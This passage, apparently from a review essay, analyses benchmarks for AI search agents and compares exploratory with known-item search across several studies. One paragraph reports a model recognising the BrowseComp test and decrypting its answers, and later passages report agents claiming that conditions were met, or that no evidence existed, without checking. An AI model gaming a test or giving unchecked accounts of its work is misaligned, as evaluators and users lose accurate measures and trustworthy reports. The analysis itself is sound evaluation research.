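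It is unclear how much this matters on the open web. Commercial search engines also match words and use links between pages, and one that indexes individual passages might find a side remark easily. A peripheral claim can also be the more distinctive one. For example, the eggshell study in Hunt's article would probably narrow a search more than the fact that a tooth came from "a certain region". The experts' success also suggests that retrievers could find the hard pages, at least for someone who kept changing the query.

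Researchers could check this by having people rank the claims by importance and seeing whether accuracy still falls as sharply. They could also put the articles in a fixed collection, as Chen and colleagues did for BrowseComp-Plus, and record where several retrievers rank the target for each query. Wang and colleagues report neither test.

The number of pages that fit a statement may also change with the grade. Some side remarks are background facts that thousands of pages repeat, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, and others are details that almost no other page contains. The researchers didn't count the pages that fit each statement, so a low score on a hard query could come from a poor match with the search engine, a large number of fitting pages, or a failure to guess what the article was about.

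### Other pages that fit

The six systems each attempted all 663 queries, and only seven of their answers were valid pages other than the expected one. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the queries seldom have more than one answer. One objection is that systems scoring below 35% overall would not find many valid pages of any kind.

The published percentages imply 1,142 correct answers in 3,978 attempts, so the seven alternatives make up about 0.6% of the correct answers. If each query had one alternative page that was as easy to find as the target, about half of the correct answers should have been alternatives. Such pages must therefore have been rare for the queries that agents could solve.

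This is weaker evidence about the hard queries, where only 147 of 1,272 attempts succeeded. The queries that agents solved may also have had the most distinctive clues, and therefore the fewest alternative answers. If hundreds of pages had satisfied a hard query, some agent would probably have found one, but if only two or three had, agents could easily have missed them.

The labels also hide some alternatives. The seven are probably the criteria matches, in which case the count leaves out any other page that contained all three original claims. If the query had used only facts found in both Smithsonian Magazine's report and Hunt's, the judge would have treated the two as the same answer. The result supports the claim that agents rarely found pages about a different subject more strongly than the claim that each query has only one page.

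The judge accepts undiscovered alternatives, so they wouldn't make the scores unfairly low. The greater risk is that the judge rejects a valid page for not being explicit enough, and the seven answers it accepted can't show how often that happened.

### Short searches and older models

The commercial systems typically made one or two searches per query, while the open-source agents often made more than five. All the systems except CognitiveKernel-Pro had similar accuracy, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the commercial systems search more efficiently. This conclusion is fair for the easy queries, where one good search may be enough.

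The same numbers suggest that the commercial systems gave up too early on the hard queries or answered without enough checking. An agent needs to search again if its first search guesses the wrong subject, and it needs to open the articles if it finds five plausible ones. For comparison, GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus. The researchers didn't test whether GPT-4o, Gemini or Sonar would have found more pages by searching longer. Every query had an answer, but the researchers also told every agent how to report that it had found no source, which gave it an easy way to stop.

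The systems were already behind the best available when they were tested. DeepResearcher's published record is dated September 23, 2025, and its query is about GPT-5, but GPT-5 wasn't tested. GPT-4o, one of the systems tested, had scored only 1.9% on BrowseComp with browsing, so its low score on hard queries is weak evidence about agents that are good at long searches.

Nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on *Needle in the Web*. Newer models may do much better, especially those that search for longer and open more pages. A new run wouldn't exactly repeat the original test, because some of the articles may have moved or changed since 2025, and newer models may have seen them in training.

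## Searching without a settled goal

Information scientists had used the term "exploratory search" for almost twenty years before *Needle in the Web*. They used it for searches in which nobody, including the searcher, could have said beforehand which page was the right one.

### Learning what to look for

*Supporting Exploratory Search*, which introduced a special section of *Communications of the ACM* in 2006, gives the example of someone who wants classical music they might enjoy but doesn't know what Beethoven or Berlioz sounds like. They can only type a tentative query and see what comes back. If they listen to a few pieces and discover that they like string quartets, that changes both their next query and what they would count as a good result.

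In the same special section, Gary Marchionini contrasted exploratory search with lookup. A person looking something up can say what they want, so a carefully planned query works well. In exploratory search, people learn and investigate by mixing queries with browsing. Checking when a museum closes is a lookup. Deciding whether to train as a curator may involve dozens of lookups, but no list made at the start would cover everything the person ends up needing to know.

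*Exploratory Search* (White and Roth, 2009) defines the term by both the problem and the behaviour. The problem is "open-ended, persistent, and multifaceted", and the searching is "opportunistic, iterative, and multitactical". Either can occur without the other. For example, someone hunting for a lost article may try one tactic after another for an hour while still wanting the same article.

Around 1980, Nicholas Belkin explained that people struggle to state such needs because of the "anomalous state of knowledge" that makes them search. They notice a gap in what they know, but the gap itself keeps them from specifying what would fill it. In Marcia Bates's 1989 "berrypicking" model, people collect useful pieces one at a time from different places. Each piece may change the query and the aim behind it, so no single list of results satisfies the need.

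*Supporting Exploratory Search* acknowledges that almost all searches are exploratory to some degree, so exploratory search has no sharp boundary. It also says that researchers at the time had no way to measure how well a system supports exploration. Measuring this with a benchmark is especially hard because its designers need to decide on the correct answer before the search begins.

### Known items, including half-forgotten ones

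Known-item search also includes the simpler case of a library user who knows a book's author and title. Researchers use the term "tip-of-the-tongue request" when someone has come across an item before but can't recall its name.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared tasks, added a track on these requests in 2023. In the first round, systems had to rank a film's Wikipedia page near the top of their results, given a description from someone who had forgotten the title. Later rounds added landmarks and celebrities. Such descriptions can be wrong as well as incomplete, because people misremember details.

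By these definitions, the queries in *Needle in the Web* are closer to known-item search. They are multifaceted, since each combines three statements. But they aren't open-ended, because one page completes the task, and they are hardly persistent, because the experts who succeeded took five to seven minutes on average. The reader trying to find the article about the rhino tooth again is making a tip-of-the-tongue request. An agent may have to explore to find the article, but its goal stays the same.

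The match isn't exact. A program took the statements from the article, so they contain none of the false details that human memory adds. The hard queries use the article's least central claims, which a reader is unlikely to remember. The judge also accepts any page that fits, while someone looking for one particular article would reject any other.

Wang and colleagues fixed a target for practical reasons. They acknowledge that a request to learn about SpaceX's rockets is hard to grade because it has no single correct answer. They also wanted to stop agents from combining pages that contradict one another, since agents are still poor at judging which of two conflicting pages is right. A single page is usually consistent with itself, so asking for one let the researchers leave fact-checking out of the test. Fixing a target is a reasonable way to get gradable queries, but it removes the changing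 goal that makes a search exploratory in the older sense.

### Three conditions that people call vague

A request can seem vague because the searcher describes the target poorly, because the words fit more than one thing, or because the searcher hasn't decided what they want. An agent should respond differently to each.

A reader who has forgotten the title of a novel in which a beekeeper solves a murder has a fixed target but a poor description of it. The web contains enough information to identify the book, so a better search can find it, and she will probably recognise it when she sees it. *Needle in the Web* mostly tests this kind of search.

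She may instead ask when the Washington County beekeepers' association began, without saying which state she means. Her request is ambiguous, and an agent could read about every Washington County without learning which one she had in mind. She knows which one she means, though, so the agent would only need to ask her.

Or she may be wondering whether to keep bees at all. Asking her exactly what she wants won't help much, because she doesn't know yet. She might start with the cost of a hive, read that honeybees can compete with wild bees, and end up planning a wildflower garden. An agent can help most by showing her something useful and letting her change direction.

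Many requests mix these conditions, and ratings of vagueness can also mix them. For example, the exploration axis in *ResearchRubrics* counts the important points a request leaves open, whether or not the person asking has already decided them.

### Requests that also fit something else

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that searching alone shouldn't be able to settle. For each one, an annotator chose an obscure target and a better-known thing that resembles it, then wrote a question using only what the two have in common. A hidden file holds the facts that set the target apart. In each round, an agent can search, answer, or put a yes-or-no question to a simulated user, a language model that replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know" based on the file.

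The annotators checked the first five pages of Google results by hand to make sure a direct search didn't answer the question. They also revised any question that at least two of three strong models could answer without asking.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers under different conditions. The last column shows the share of rounds a model spent asking when it could also search.

| Model | Search only | Ask only | Search and ask | Given the hidden facts | Rounds spent asking |
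|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 67.9 | 30.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 65.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 70.0 | 11.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 59.1 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 64.8 | 0.3 |

GPT-5's 13.7% was the best score among 17 models that could both search and ask questions. When given the hidden facts, models could answer most of the questions. The percentages imply that some conditions used 210 questions and others 193, so differences of a point or two mean little.

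All six models did better when they could only ask than when they could also search. An extra tool doesn't make a question harder, so the models most likely searched when they should have asked. Frequent asking wasn't enough, though. GPT-4o-mini asked in 74% of its rounds but answered only 7.1% of the questions correctly.

When Deng and colleagues made GPT-5 ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy on a sample of 50 questions rose from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained much less. The researchers attribute 70.5% of GPT-5's errors to answering after asking little or nothing. They attribute 87.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors to choosing the wrong candidate despite having asked and searched.

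They conclude that the main problem is overconfidence. This fits GPT-5 better than Claude Sonnet 4, and the test's design exaggerates the problem. The correct answer is always the lesser-known of the two things, so an agent that assumes the user means the famous one always fails. In ordinary use, that assumption would often be right. The yes-or-no format also slows the agent down, because it has to guess the distinguishing detail before it can ask about it. When the simulated user could reply freely, GPT-5's score rose to 25.7%, still far below 67.9%, so the format explains only part of the gap.

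### Ambiguity in the middle of a chain

Ambiguity can also arise partway through a multi-step question. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) present DiscoBench, a mostly Chinese benchmark of 211 such questions. They started with clear multi-hop questions and made one to three steps in each ambiguous, for a total of 463 ambiguous points.

One question begins with an award-winning game by the Chinese studio Pathea Games. The original version named the award, but this version omits it, so both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* fit. An agent that picks the wrong game can still find a publisher and continue, and no later step reveals the mistake. If the agent asks a well-aimed question, the simulated user names the award.

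Other ambiguous points leave out a date, so several versions of a fact fit, or leave unclear which ranking the user means. Some contain an error. One question calls the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi", a nickname that doesn't exist, and the user corrects it to the "Land of Windmills" if asked. Models generally detected errors more easily than other kinds of ambiguity, probably because a false statement conflicts with the search results, while a search on an ambiguous one still returns a plausible answer.

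The table shows accuracy for the five models that also attempted unambiguous questions, and the average number of times they asked for clarification when not warned about ambiguity.

| Model | Ambiguous, no warning | Ambiguous, with warning | Unambiguous | Clarifications sought per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1 | 50.2 | 71.4 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 53.1 | 81.0 | 0.81 |
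| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5 | 38.9 | 74.4 | 0.64 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1 | 24.2 | 45.5 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 | 42.9 | 0.61 |

Ambiguity lowered these models' scores by between 27 and 40 points. The models rarely asked for clarification even once per question, although the average question has 2.2 ambiguities. Some of that shortfall is because agents failed early and never reached the later ambiguities. A warning made models ask more often, but average accuracy across ten models rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as often after a warning but scored about a point lower.

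Deciding when to ask for clarification and what to ask seem to be separate skills. Qwen3.6-Max made only 0.07 requests per question, about fifteen in all, but 95% of them addressed the real ambiguity. MiniMax-M2.7 made almost nine times as many requests, and 79% of them addressed it.

Tao and colleagues also compared how nine models handled 146 ambiguous points that all nine reached. Models that searched and then asked passed 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after three or fewer searches and 51.9% for those that guessed after more than three. Asking helps so much partly because the simulated user replies with a clue designed to resolve the ambiguity. Models probably search longer at points they find difficult, so the slightly lower pass rate after longer searches doesn't show that searching does harm.

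An agent that guesses correctly at 55% of ambiguous points, and makes no other mistakes, would get through three of them about one time in six.

### Papers that might inspire a project

A researcher starting a project often can't say which earlier ideas would help. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, tested whether search systems could find them. They asked 184 lead authors which earlier papers had advanced or could have advanced the projects behind 207 recent computer-science papers, including earlier papers they hadn't come across at the time.

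For each project, a language model drafted a description of what the authors knew and wanted to find out before they had their main results, and the authors corrected it. This gave 207 broad questions and 687 narrower ones that approach a project from a particular subfield. A system has to search a collection of about 191,000 papers for the ones the authors credited, and it can only search work published before the project's own paper. The main tests used GPT-4.1 and o3, whose training data ended before any of the 207 papers appeared.

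The table shows each system's recall, in percent, among the first 20 papers it returned. The last column is the average of the other columns, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| System | Broad questions | Narrow questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one search | 37 | 51 | 48 |
| Gemini Embedding 2, one search | 38 | 46 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 agent using Gemini Embedding 2 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
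| o3 deep-research agent using Gemini Embedding 2 | 33 | 38 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 agent matching words only | 6 | 9 | 8 |

Kim and colleagues emphasise that the best of these agents scored 42%, while the best retriever scored 48%. However, the agent used a different retriever, which scored only about two points more than the agent when used by itself. Qwen3-Embedding-8B may also have had an advantage, because it had helped choose the uncited papers that the authors reviewed, and 44% of the credited papers for narrow questions were from that group. On broad questions, where nearly all the credited papers came from the projects' own bibliographies, it did no better than Gemini Embedding 2. Still, the agents' repeated searching brought no benefit, which is surprising given how much it helps on BrowseComp.

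Most of the credited papers that the GPT-4.1 agent missed never turned up in its searches, which found only 46% of them all. Reading more than the abstracts of the papers it found changed its recall by at most 4 points. Having GPT-4.1 reword the questions before a single search didn't reliably help either.

A retriever looks for papers that resemble the query, but a useful idea may come from a paper on another subject. The credited papers were no closer to the questions, in wording or in embeddings, than papers the authors had rejected. This comparison is somewhat biased against the retrievers, because they had helped select the papers for review, so some of the rejected papers were there because they resembled the question.

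Another experiment gave an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash the bibliography of the finished paper, which contained 95% of the credited papers for broad questions. The agent's recall on those questions rose from 39% to 74%. Knowing where to look therefore helped a lot, but the agent still left out about a quarter of the credited papers, so recognising useful papers is difficult too.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51% across all the questions, although it may have seen the finished papers in training. The highest achievable score is unknown. In a small test on one project, coauthors picked out only 43% to 60% of the papers the first author had credited. Authors may also see a paper's influence more clearly in hindsight than they could have at the start.

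*ScholarCatalyst* is closer to exploratory search than *Needle in the Web*, because its questions don't describe the papers that would answer them. But its list of correct papers is fixed, and no researcher reads the first results and changes the question. It tests whether a system can find unexpected papers that help with a stated problem, which is only one part of searching without a settled goal.

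### What agents search for in practice

In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million search requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, an open search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions and used a language model to label the intent of about 113,000 sessions with two to ten queries. Of these, the model labeled 88.6% as looking for facts, 7.4% as reasoning through a complex question, and 4.0% as finding out how to do something.

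These figures can't show how common exploratory or known-item search is, because neither was among the labels. A session about whether to keep bees would have to be labeled as seeking facts, reasoning or instructions. The labels also describe the agents' queries rather than the users' original requests, which the service never received, so an agent that breaks a broad request into small look-ups would appear to be seeking facts.

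The requests came from only 558 internet addresses, with about 7,000 sessions per address, which suggests that automated experiments produced many of them. Ning and colleagues compared a million of the queries with the questions in four benchmarks and found that fewer than 0.4% were similar. But an agent working on a benchmark question usually splits it into shorter queries that may not resemble the original, so the check could have missed much of the benchmark traffic. The four benchmarks also didn't include BrowseComp.

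The logs show that reading shapes later queries. On average, 54% of the new terms in a query had already appeared in documents the service returned earlier in the session. Berrypicking involves this kind of borrowing, but an agent following a fixed chain of hops would also do it whenever it copied a name from one page into its next query. Agents looking for facts repeated themselves more as a session went on, while those reasoning through a question kept trying different aspects of the subject.

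The study probably also misses the longest exploratory searches. Ning and colleagues started a new session after any gap of more than ten minutes, so they would have counted two searches if someone read for an hour and then sent the agent back with a different question.

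## How large the gap between the two kinds of search is

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents that succeed at complex reasoning search still struggle with fuzzy exploratory search. They base this on the drop in accuracy from their easy queries to their hard ones. But all those queries are vague, so the drop doesn't measure how the same agents would do on explicit ones. To measure a gap, researchers would need to test the same systems on both kinds of search, with the same tools and budget, on questions that take people about the same effort. No experiment appears to have met all these conditions, though some come closer than others.

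### BrowseComp scores since April 2025

The claim looks most convincing beside recent BrowseComp scores.

| Date | System | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9 |
| November 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 |
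| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 |

The first two scores are OpenAI's own. The next two come from Wizwand's page of published results, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, and their dates are those of the page's entries. The last four come from OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Zhao and colleagues describe a rise from 30% to over 90% in about ten months, ending in May 2026. Their starting point leaves out Deep Research, which had already passed 50%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced newer models in November, so the record may be higher by now.

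Part of the rise may come from agents obtaining the test's answers rather than searching better. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where agents can find them while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Leaks probably don't explain most of the increase, because GPT-5.5 reached 83% on BrowseComp-Plus, where agents can search only a fixed set of documents. However, a model could still have seen leaked answers in training.

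Scores also depend on test conditions, which developers choose themselves. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level. *LiveBrowseComp* set fixed limits, under which the best score in May 2026 was 77%. Zhao and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 58.8% to 72.9% without changing the model. They reset its record when its memory was nearly full and had it check each answer before submitting it.

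### Systems of different generations

GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on BrowseComp and the best score on *Needle in the Web*, about 33%, are almost 60 points apart. But the second score belongs to Perplexity Sonar, which Wang and colleagues tested in 2025. GPT-4o has scores on both benchmarks, and its results look quite different:

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | People (%) | Time people had per question |
|---|---|---|---|
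| BrowseComp | 1.9 | 30 | at least two hours before giving up |
| *Needle in the Web*, all queries | 32.9 | 81 | up to 15 minutes |
| *Needle in the Web*, hard queries | 12.3 | 79 | up to 15 minutes |

GPT-4o scored 17 times as high on the vague queries, the opposite of what the claim predicts. But this doesn't show that vague search is easier for agents, because OpenAI's filtering of the questions had pushed GPT-4o's BrowseComp score towards zero, and GPT-4o may have had different browsing tools in the two tests.

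BrowseComp is also much harder for people. Adjusting for this by dividing GPT-4o's score by the human score gives 6% on BrowseComp, 41% on *Needle in the Web* as a whole, and 16% on its hard queries. This adjustment is crude because the people who tried the vague queries were experts in the relevant fields and the BrowseComp annotators were not. Still, these figures don't suggest that GPT-4o was especially weak at vague search.

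Scores can fall just as steeply between two benchmarks of multi-step questions. The best score Zhao and colleagues recorded on *LoHoSearch*, about 35%, is close to Sonar's on *Needle in the Web*. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49 points lower on *LoHoSearch* than on BrowseComp. A drop of that size on a benchmark of vague queries would therefore not, by itself, show a weakness at vague search.

### The same systems on explicit and vague tasks

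SciExplore allows a better comparison because Tang and colleagues gave the same systems both kinds of task. Its 39 database tasks are explicit and take several steps, while its 32 literature tasks describe a paper vaguely. To write a literature task, an expert described a paper's main ideas so broadly that they could fit many others, then added details that don't help an agent search but can confirm the right paper once it is found.

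One literature task asks for the title of a paper whose authors used a surface growth method and obtained various mixed crystals by adjusting the "feed ratio". The paper has six figures, appeared after 2018 and has at least one author named Wang. The answer is *A solid-solution approach for controllable photomechanical crystalline materials*.

These are the scores of the six systems that could search:

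| System | Explicit database tasks (%) | Vague literature tasks (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 23.08 | 43.75 | +20.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 35.90 | 56.25 | +20.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 33.33 | 53.12 | +19.8 |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 15.38 | 34.38 | +19.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.59 | 50.00 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with search | 17.95 | 9.38 | −8.6 |

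Five of the six systems did better on the vague tasks, averaging 30% on the database tasks and 47.5% on the literature tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the exception, but its scores deserve little weight. Its results on the database, literature and missing-reference tasks (17.95, 9.38 and 9.66) are identical to those of GPT-5.1 without search, as are its database scores at every number of hops. This could be chance, but a copying error in one of the two rows is more likely.

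Without search, the order was reversed, and all seven models tested did worse on the vague literature tasks than on the explicit database tasks. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 12.5% of the literature tasks and 23% of the database tasks from memory. Search added 41 points to its score on the literature tasks and 10 points on the database tasks. GPT-5.1 gained 25 points on the literature tasks and lost about 3 on the database tasks. If these models had been bad at turning a vague description into useful queries, search should not have helped them so much on the literature tasks.

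However, the two sets differ in how easily an agent can reach the answers, as well as in vagueness. The database tasks draw on specialised collections such as UniProt, for proteins, and PubChem, for chemicals. An agent that relies on a web search engine may have trouble reaching the right record even when the request is clear. Research papers are easier to reach because ordinary search engines index their titles and abstracts.

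The task sets are also small. Gemini 3 Pro solved 13 of the 39 database tasks and 17 of the 32 literature tasks. If the two kinds were equally hard, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The same pattern in five systems is somewhat more convincing than in one, but all five attempted the same tasks, so a few unusually easy papers could have raised all their scores. Tang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark four times and found little variation. This rules out lucky runs, but the choice of tasks could still be unrepresentative.

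Both sets passed the ten-minute filter with human annotators, so the human effort they require is more comparable than it is between BrowseComp and *Needle in the Web*. But the filter sets only a minimum difficulty, and it may favour the agents on one kind of task. An annotator may give up on a vague description of chemistry because they don't know the field's vocabulary, while a model trained on thousands of chemistry papers can produce better search terms.

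The published failures are hard to sort into explicit and vague tasks. One agent had to find mutations in the RNLS gene that are statistically linked to amyloid deposits in the brain, and report how common they are in the Amish population. The agent's record shows that it searched twice and then declared that it could find no evidence of any such link. Tang and colleagues classify this as giving up in the face of ambiguity, although the request explicitly named the gene, the trait and the database for the frequencies.

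Another agent had to identify a paper on "a coupling method" with more than 50 references and a figure containing five spectra. It found a paper on roughly the right subject and claimed that it met both conditions. Its only evidence for the number of references was that papers on that topic in that journal typically have that many. The agent failed because it didn't check the precise parts of an otherwise vague description.

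Two of the agents also have BrowseComp scores. Wizwand lists 43.4% for Tongyi DeepResearch and 51.5% for OpenAI Deep Research, and they solved 50% and 44% of the literature tasks, respectively. The versions tested may differ, and scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. But both agents were good at BrowseComp by 2025 standards, and neither did badly at finding papers from vague descriptions.

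### Finding a video from a description

In the Video Browser Showdown, experts race to find scenes in large video collections. In one kind of task, they read a description of a single scene and receive more hints as time passes. This is known-item search, like looking for the half-remembered article. In *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?*, Jäckl, Vopálková and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of these tasks from past contests to a system of agents that ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and used the search software that had won the 2026 contest.

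Each of three runs solved nine of the 11 tasks. On eight of the nine tasks that both agents and experts solved, at least one agent run was faster than the fastest expert. Across all the settings that Jäckl and colleagues tried, the right scene ranked outside the top 100 after the first query in 46% of successful runs, and the agents reached it by rewording the query or changing their search method.

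The contest rules helped the video agents, because the software accepts or rejects each submission and lets the searcher continue. An agent on *Needle in the Web* can submit only one answer and gets no feedback. Across the three runs, the video agents made 59 wrong submissions and 27 correct ones, while the experts made only 10 wrong ones. Many of the agents' mistakes came from submitting too early. When Jäckl and colleagues showed 28 of the early wrong choices to the component that had made them, with all the hints, it rejected 26.

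In another test, the agents had to find a video clip from a written description. They came close to the experts on a varied collection, did much worse on marine videos and solved none of the tasks on surgical footage. In 146 of 154 failed runs on the marine and surgical collections, the right scene never appeared in the results. The descriptions came from the same process for every collection, but a description of a fish or an operation fits many more scenes when the whole collection shows fish or operations. The number of similar candidates probably explains much of this drop. Written descriptions also lose visual details that the human contestants could see.

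The experiment can't measure a gap because the agents had no explicit multi-step tasks for comparison. It also covers video, and Jäckl and colleagues chose well-specified descriptions. But it shows that even a fairly small model can find a particular item from a description with a good search engine and the chance to try again.

### Reasons to expect a gap

Training gives one reason to expect agents to be weaker at vague search. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and a program rewards the successful attempts. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues explain that training a search agent this way requires questions together with verifiers, and that realistic tasks beyond "entity-centric web questions" are difficult to generate. A program can easily check a name or a date, but not whether a page suited someone's vague purpose. An agent trained to find names and dates therefore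 gets a lot of practice at identifying things but little at judging how well a whole page fits a request. DeepResearcher, for example, was built for short answers.

This argument is weaker for the queries in *Needle in the Web* than for open-ended exploration. Wang and colleagues generated and graded their queries automatically, so a developer could produce similar ones for training. *DR Tulu 2* also generates research tasks and verifiers from a collection of documents, and a small agent trained on such tasks led other open research agents on nine of ten benchmarks. To test whether rewards for short answers cause a weakness, researchers could train one copy of a model on single-answer questions and another on vague queries, then test both on both kinds, which none of the experiments above did.

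The best measurement supporting a gap is a comparison of agents with people on *Needle in the Web*. From easy to hard queries, the average accuracy of the six systems fell from 47% to 12%, while the experts' accuracy fell only from 86% to 79%. Those agents were evidently much worse than people at using peripheral clues, but this weakness is different from difficulty with vague wording.

*ScholarCatalyst* offers some evidence that agents are also weak at searches where the request doesn't describe the target at all. Repeated searching did not help agents there. Low scores on requests that need clarification are a separate matter, because only the user can supply the missing fact.

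Researchers could easily test Wang and colleagues' claim directly by giving the study's 663 queries to an agent that scores 90% on BrowseComp, after replacing any target pages that have disappeared. If the agent matched the experts' 81%, the supposed gap would mostly disappear. If it still scored near 35%, that would be much stronger evidence of a gap than any result so far.

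## Whether difficulty grades measure the limits of agents

Agents did much worse on the hard queries in *Needle in the Web* than on the easy ones, but "hard" there only means that a query uses an article's peripheral claims. A difficulty grade is a benchmark's label or number for how hard a question is. It can be based on how someone built the question, how people did on it, or how a particular model did. Any of these methods can give a high grade to a question that a well-equipped agent answers easily, so a low score on questions graded as hard does not by itself show that agents have reached a limit.

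### Grades based on how a question was built

Hops, constraints and table cells are easy to count, and the count is the same whoever attempts the question. But it may leave out whatever makes the question hard.

*Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) sorted the questions of two benchmarks into five difficulty levels, from easy to hard. It graded questions from BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, by the number of constraints in each, as counted by Gemini 2.5 Flash. It graded WideSearch questions by the number of cells in the reference table, which exceeded 1,500 at the hardest level.

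Lan and colleagues tested a new way for agents to keep records. Most agents keep their plans and findings in one running text. The agent in *Table-as-Search* keeps a table in a separate database, with a row for each candidate and a column for each constraint or required fact. An empty cell marks something it still has to look up. A main agent decides whether to add rows or fill cells, and sub-agents do the searching. The researchers compared this system with sub-agents that had no table.

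On BrowseComp-ZH, the table agent led by 14.3 points at the medium-hard level and 17.9 at the hard level. Its scores on the hard questions were similar to or higher than its scores on easier ones. The number of constraints evidently predicted difficulty poorly for this agent. An extra constraint is one more thing to check, but it also rules out candidates and gives the agent something else to search for.

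Table size was a better guide. With Claude Sonnet 4, the table agent's lead on WideSearch grew from 1.7 points at the medium-hard level to 13.3 at the hard level, mainly because the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the table agent had a cell score of 32.3 on the largest tables, compared with 21.4 for the ordinary agents. Each comparison used the same model and tasks, so part of the difficulty came from keeping track of results. The WideSearch comparison used only 50 tasks, or about ten per level if evenly divided, so these gaps are rough.

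### Grades based on human effort

Grading questions by whether people fail them, or by how long people take, reflects everything that makes a question hard for people, including factors nobody thought to measure. For *LiveBrowseComp*, three annotators tried each draft question, and the researchers dropped it if any annotator solved it within 30 minutes. This filter keeps both a question that takes 31 minutes and one that takes ten hours.

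The same researchers had a separate group of people attempt questions from both BrowseComp and the new benchmark. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each. All eleven models, however, did worse on the new benchmark, by 29 points on average. The drops ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0, somewhat smaller than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract. Questions that are equally hard for people can therefore differ in difficulty for agents, which can answer some of the older questions from memory.

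In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of office-style computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks expected to be hard for people were also hard for agents. But only 11.1% of the tasks rated easy for people were easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard, because agents had trouble reading the screen and operating the programs. The percentages for easy tasks are consistent with a group of only nine, so they are imprecise. Search probably has similar mismatches in both directions. An agent can read fifty pages in a few minutes, but a page that blocks automated visitors may stop it even though a person can open the same page normally.

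### Grades based on a model's failures

Benchmark designers often test their draft questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. OpenAI did this for BrowseComp, and Zhao and colleagues removed LoHoSearch questions that an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly solved. This removes easy questions, but it also keeps questions that the model failed by chance.

Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, and its reference model has an 80% chance of solving each question in one half and a 20% chance in the other. The model would solve about 50% overall. The team runs the model once on each question and keeps only the questions the model fails, about 100 from the easier half and 400 from the harder half. If the team reports the results of that run, the model scores zero on the finished benchmark. On a new run, it would solve about 80 of the 100 easier questions and 80 of the 400 harder ones,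 or 32% of the benchmark.

Suppose another model also solves 50% of the drafts, but its strengths are unrelated to the reference model's. The filter doesn't specifically remove the questions this model is good at, so the model still scores about 50%. It appears 18 points better than the reference model, although the two were equally good on the drafts. A closely related model, with strengths and weaknesses similar to the reference model's, would score somewhere in between.

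Requiring three failures in a row would remove nearly all chance failures. About 260 questions would remain, only four of them from the easier half. But the reference model would then score 21% on a fresh attempt, while the unrelated model would still score 50%. Stricter filtering selects questions that are reliably hard for one model, but makes it less fair to compare that model with others.

The filter also exaggerates progress. If a developer replaces the reference model with a new one that is no better overall but has different strengths, the score will still rise. Some of the improvement since GPT-4o's 1.9% on BrowseComp probably comes from this effect, though far too little to explain scores above 90%.

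### A common scale for people and agents

Averaging the failure rates of many models reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the average still depends on who took the test. A question looks harder if mostly weak models attempted it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) therefore recommends item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the probability of a correct answer is

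P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

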